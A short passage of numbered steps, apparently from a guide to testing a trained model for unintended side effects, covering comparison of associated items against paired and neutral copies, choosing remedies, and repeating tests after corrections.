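5. Compare each associated item with its pair and with the neutral copies, and use the table of predictions to identify the likely cause. Then choose the remedy that suits it, such as examples that judge the item on its own merits if only that item has changed.
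6. Repeat the tests after any correction and again on the finished model. Include some prompts that resemble the training data, because a side effect may appear only there.
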